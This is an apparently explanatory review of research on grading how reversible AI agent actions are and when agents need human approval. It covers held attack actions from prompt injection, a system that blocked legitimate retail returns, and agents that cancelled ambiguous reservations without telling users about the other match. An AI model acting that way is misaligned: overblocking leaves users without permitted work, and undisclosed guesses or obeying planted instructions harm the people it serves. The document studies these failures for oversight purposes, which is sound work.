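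In *DelegationBench* (2026), three independent annotators did a related task, deciding when an agent should stop. For each of 156 scenarios, they each chose one of four responses, including acting, asking and refusing. Their agreement was 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.54 when the only question was whether the agent should act.

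Agreement was worse in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), where three annotators used one rubric to mark which of 56 agent actions called for an intervention. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. Reversibility could be easier to agree on, because whether a backup exists is a matter of fact. But graders would need to know whether one exists, and they would need a stated limit on which effects count.

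### What the grades add to existing labels

The registry covers 20 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. It puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, the irreversible class. R4 therefore contains more than half of the tools that change anything. These figures count tools rather than calls, so they don't show how often agents act irreversibly.

Waghmare and Sufi found usable hints for 481 of the tools and converted them into classes. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 of these tools (24.5%). It was higher for 85 and lower for 33.

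The overall match rate makes the hints look more accurate than they are, because most of the matches are read-only tools. Among the 178 tools that the registry classes above R0, the hints gave the same class for 83 (47%). None of the 13 compensable (R2) tools matched, because no combination of hints produces R2.

Many mismatches don't change what the agent may do. For example, a tool that moves from R3 to R4 needs approval either way. But for 61 tools, the mismatch changed whether the agent needed approval. Going by the hints, the agent would have used 20 tools without the approval that the registry requires, and asked for approval to use 41 tools for which the registry doesn't require it.

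The comparison can't show which set of labels is better. For 61 of 481 tools, or about 13%, the hints and the registry differ on whether to ask, while the registry and its own coauthor differ for an estimated 18%. This estimate is rough because it relies heavily on six of the 34 R0 tools that Sufi graded, but the registry is still too uncertain to be used as the standard for judging the hints.

The software also chose the expected class in all 738 checks of its rules. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules but not whether the rules are right.

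### Approval decisions in recorded runs

To see which actions the ladder would stop, Waghmare and Sufi applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, the agent read data that contained an attacker's hidden instructions. The other 1,209 runs were benign.

The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could identify the action responsible. They then checked whether each rule would have held that action for approval, and how often the rule would have interrupted the benign runs.

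| Rule | Attack actions held, of 29 | Approval requests in benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Ladder with session guard, web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |
| Ladder with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Ladder with every web visit as R4 | 29 | 1,911 |

The session guard checks for calls that could leak what the agent has read. With this guard, the ladder held all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the rule that requires approval for every write, with only nine more approval requests in benign runs.

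The whole gain comes from how the guard treats web visits, since a web address can carry such data. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reads, the ladder held 18 attack actions, no more than the simple rule. When they put every web visit in R4, it held all 29 without tracking what the agent had read. A company could probably get most of the benefit by keeping its read/write rule and adding approval for visits to unfamiliar sites.

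The 11 extra cases all involved a simulated workspace in Slack, a chat service for companies. The guard made 47 requests in 21 benign runs there, 38% more than the 34 under the read/write rule. It made four fewer requests in simulated office tasks and the same number everywhere else. The overall increase of 0.5% would therefore mislead a company whose agents mostly work in chat.

The replay also provides little evidence on whether five grades are useful, because it treats R2, R3 and R4 alike. The principal in the simulation had no budget for compensable actions, so every grade above R1 led to the same approval request. A test with a budget could show whether separating a refundable booking from an irreversible email reduces the number of approvals needed.

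Waghmare and Sufi tested prior-state capture, which can move a file change down to R1. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 qualified, and the simulated backup restored all 15 exactly. But only one was in a benign run, so capture removed one of 1,904 requests. The other 14 were in runs with planted instructions, where a request might have alerted somebody to the attack.

Since the runs had already happened, no one approved or refused anything, and the agent couldn't react to a refusal. Holding an attack action helps only if the approver recognises it as an attack. The approver would also have been interrupted in most of the 770 benign runs that succeeded. Only 119 would have finished without an interruption under the guard, and 118 under the read/write rule.

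### Effects on task completion

A scheme that makes an agent safer might also stop it from doing its job. *POLAR* tested its system with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Each model made 150 runs per domain with the system and 150 without it, and each run was scored on task completion. The table gives the change in the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

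| Model | Airline score without the system | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

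The average rose in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18, while the two stronger ones did worse. Five of the six models did worse on retail tasks.

Some of these changes could be chance, and errors such as timeouts removed more than half of one model's retail runs. A second analysis compared runs only where the same task had finished both with and without the system. It found gains, with 95% confidence intervals entirely above zero, for Llama on airline and telecom tasks and for Qwen3 8B and Nemotron on airline tasks. It found losses, with intervals entirely below zero, for Qwen3.5 27B on airline and retail tasks and for Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-120B on retail tasks.

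The list of blocked actions helps explain the retail losses. With gpt-oss-120B, the system blocked 150 attempts to return delivered goods and 103 attempts to exchange them. It scores such actions 0 because they have effects outside the system. But a customer who asks to return a jacket wants that effect, so blocking the return leaves the task undone. Across all models the system blocked 1,745 decisions, and no one has labelled which of them would have done harm.

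Under the confirmation policy, the agent asks the customer instead of refusing, which might avoid this problem. There are no usable results for this policy so far, because the archived averages conflict with the submitted table and the records needed to resolve the conflict are missing.

#### Sensitivity and ablation

A curator chooses the loss weights, so *POLAR* tested 58 combinations of them for Qwen3 8B. The average score never differed from the main setting's by more than 0.053, which is within ordinary sampling error. This suggests that small differences between curators have little effect on the average score, at least for this model, but it doesn't show that the weights are right.

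The 0.80 threshold matters more for the airline. In a log of 996 decisions with at least one possible undo path, 37% of the airline decisions had a path that met this threshold. The share fell to 18% at 0.85, and every decision passed at 0.50. The log doesn't show how task scores would change at these thresholds.

The score was also much coarser in practice than a continuous scale allows. All 979 undo plans in a separate set of approved actions scored 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 or 0.81, and a tenth of them were only just above the threshold.

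The most important result comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see which matter. The researchers ran Qwen3 8B on airline tasks with different sets of undo relations switched on.

| Version | Change in average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full scheme | +0.080 | 0.013 to 0.147 |
| Exact inverses only | +0.087 | 0.020 to 0.153 |
| Irreversible actions treated as fully reversible | +0.060 | −0.007 to 0.127 |

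The airline has no tools that are exact inverses of each other, so the second version refuses nearly every change. It did at least as well as the full scheme. The gain for weak models may therefore come from blocking their changes altogether rather than grading them. This may be because some airline tasks call for no change, and an agent that can't change anything will do well on those tasks.

The intervals overlap and each version had its own comparison run, so grading could still contribute something. To find out, researchers would have to compare the scheme with refusing every change, on tasks where some changes are right and others are harmful. They should also include stronger models, because companies are more likely to use them.

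### Agents that know an action can be undone

An undo tool may change how an agent behaves before anyone needs it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched equally well. In the standard version, the cancellation tool's description said the action was permanent. The researchers also tested 13 agents on a version in which the description said the user could undo the cancellation at any time, and the agent had a tool for restoring the reservation.

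They tried three settings, with 80 runs per agent in each:

- **Counted.** The search showed one reservation and reported that two matched.
- **Compound request.** The search listed both, but the user first asked the agent to cancel another, unambiguous reservation.
- **First match only.** The search returned one reservation, and its description said that it always returns only the first match.

Agents that had held back acted more often when they could undo the action. With the compound request, the share of runs in which an agent acted rose by 21 to 44 percentage points for four agents. With the first match only, it rose by 29 to 38 points for three agents. The two groups may overlap, so between four and seven of the 13 agents showed a rise of this size.

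Some increase is sensible, since a mistake that costs less justifies less caution, but the chance of a mistake also matters. An agent that picks between two equally good matches will be wrong about half the time. If asking costs 3, as before, and the person catches 80% of mistakes, then under the asking rule the agent should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than 3 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 7.50. The threshold was 187.50 when only 2% of actions were mistakes. Restoring a flight on the same day might cost less than 7.50, but restoring it after the airline has resold the seat would cost more.

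An agent can limit the harm from a mistake by telling the user at once. Zhao and colleagues consider it acceptable for an agent to act on a doubtful assumption if it discloses the doubt while the user can still undo the action. For example, it could cancel the Friday flight and report that there is another on Monday. If it reports only the cancellation, the user may not learn of a mistake until the day of the trip.

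By this standard, most of the agents were careless. In the setting where mentions were counted, 12 agents acted on the reversible version, and 11 of them mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The largest increases in acting came in the other two settings, so it isn't certain that the same agents both acted more and failed to mention the other match.

Newer models may behave differently. In the counted setting with a permanent cancellation, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra always looked up the second reservation and never acted before asking. Zhao and colleagues didn't test these models on the reversible version, so their results don't show whether an undo tool would make them less careful.

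Developers could also become less careful. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that easy recovery creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. A developer might let an agent guess more often to spare users questions, because the system quietly repairs wrong guesses. The paper proposes lowering the agent's reputation score after each repair so that hidden mistakes count, but a developer worried about the score might then avoid triggering repairs. Recording every reversal and reporting it to the principal would give much of the same information without that incentive.

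### Evidence from live use

Research on agents with persistent memory has rarely addressed recovery. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 (6%), while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. None reports how often recovery from corrupted stored information succeeded or what it cost. The survey's searches deliberately favoured topics such as rollback, so they are unlikely to have missed enough work to explain the low count. But the survey counts only publications, and commercial products may offer recovery that no paper describes.

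Laboratory tests measure only part of what a real recovery takes. *Cordon* (2026), a system that groups an agent's actions into transactions, rolled back scripted failures in a median of 4.17 milliseconds. That figure covers only the rollback itself, not the hours or weeks before somebody notices a mistake.

Recovery can also cause harm. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect, and the agent then rewrote the code and carried on. In 30 of 143 such cases, the recovery caused harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate the rate at 24.6%. A check for repeated calls found only 41% of the harm, so preventing duplicates would not be enough.

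Part of the difficulty is deciding what a good recovery is. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found in a user study that people's preferences about recovery depend on the situation. A model trained on these preferences chose better recovery plans than a fixed rubric did. The researchers also built a benchmark of 50 scenarios, including recovering files and dealing with exposed personal data.

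*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) comes closest to live evidence. It collected 128 public reports of people using a recovery mechanism on real work with an agent. Recovery failed in 45 cases and was partial in 54, so it fully worked in at most 29 (23%). One user ran an undo command to remove an agent's bad edit and also lost their own unsaved work. Another found that reverting removed the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents.

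People are more likely to report a recovery that failed than one that worked, so the true success rate is probably higher than 23%. The reports are still useful because they show that the failures seen in controlled tests, including the loss of later work, also happen in practice.

There seems to be no published trial in which a company gave a graded scheme to some of its live agents and compared the harm or recovery costs with those of the rest. Waghmare and Sufi recommend live trials as a next step. Such a trial would have to be large, because serious mistakes are rare. If one task in 1,000 ended in a harmful mistake and the scheme halved that rate, the company would need about 47,000 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large company's agents could complete that many tasks fairly quickly, but someone would have to find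 the harmful mistakes in both groups, including unreported ones.
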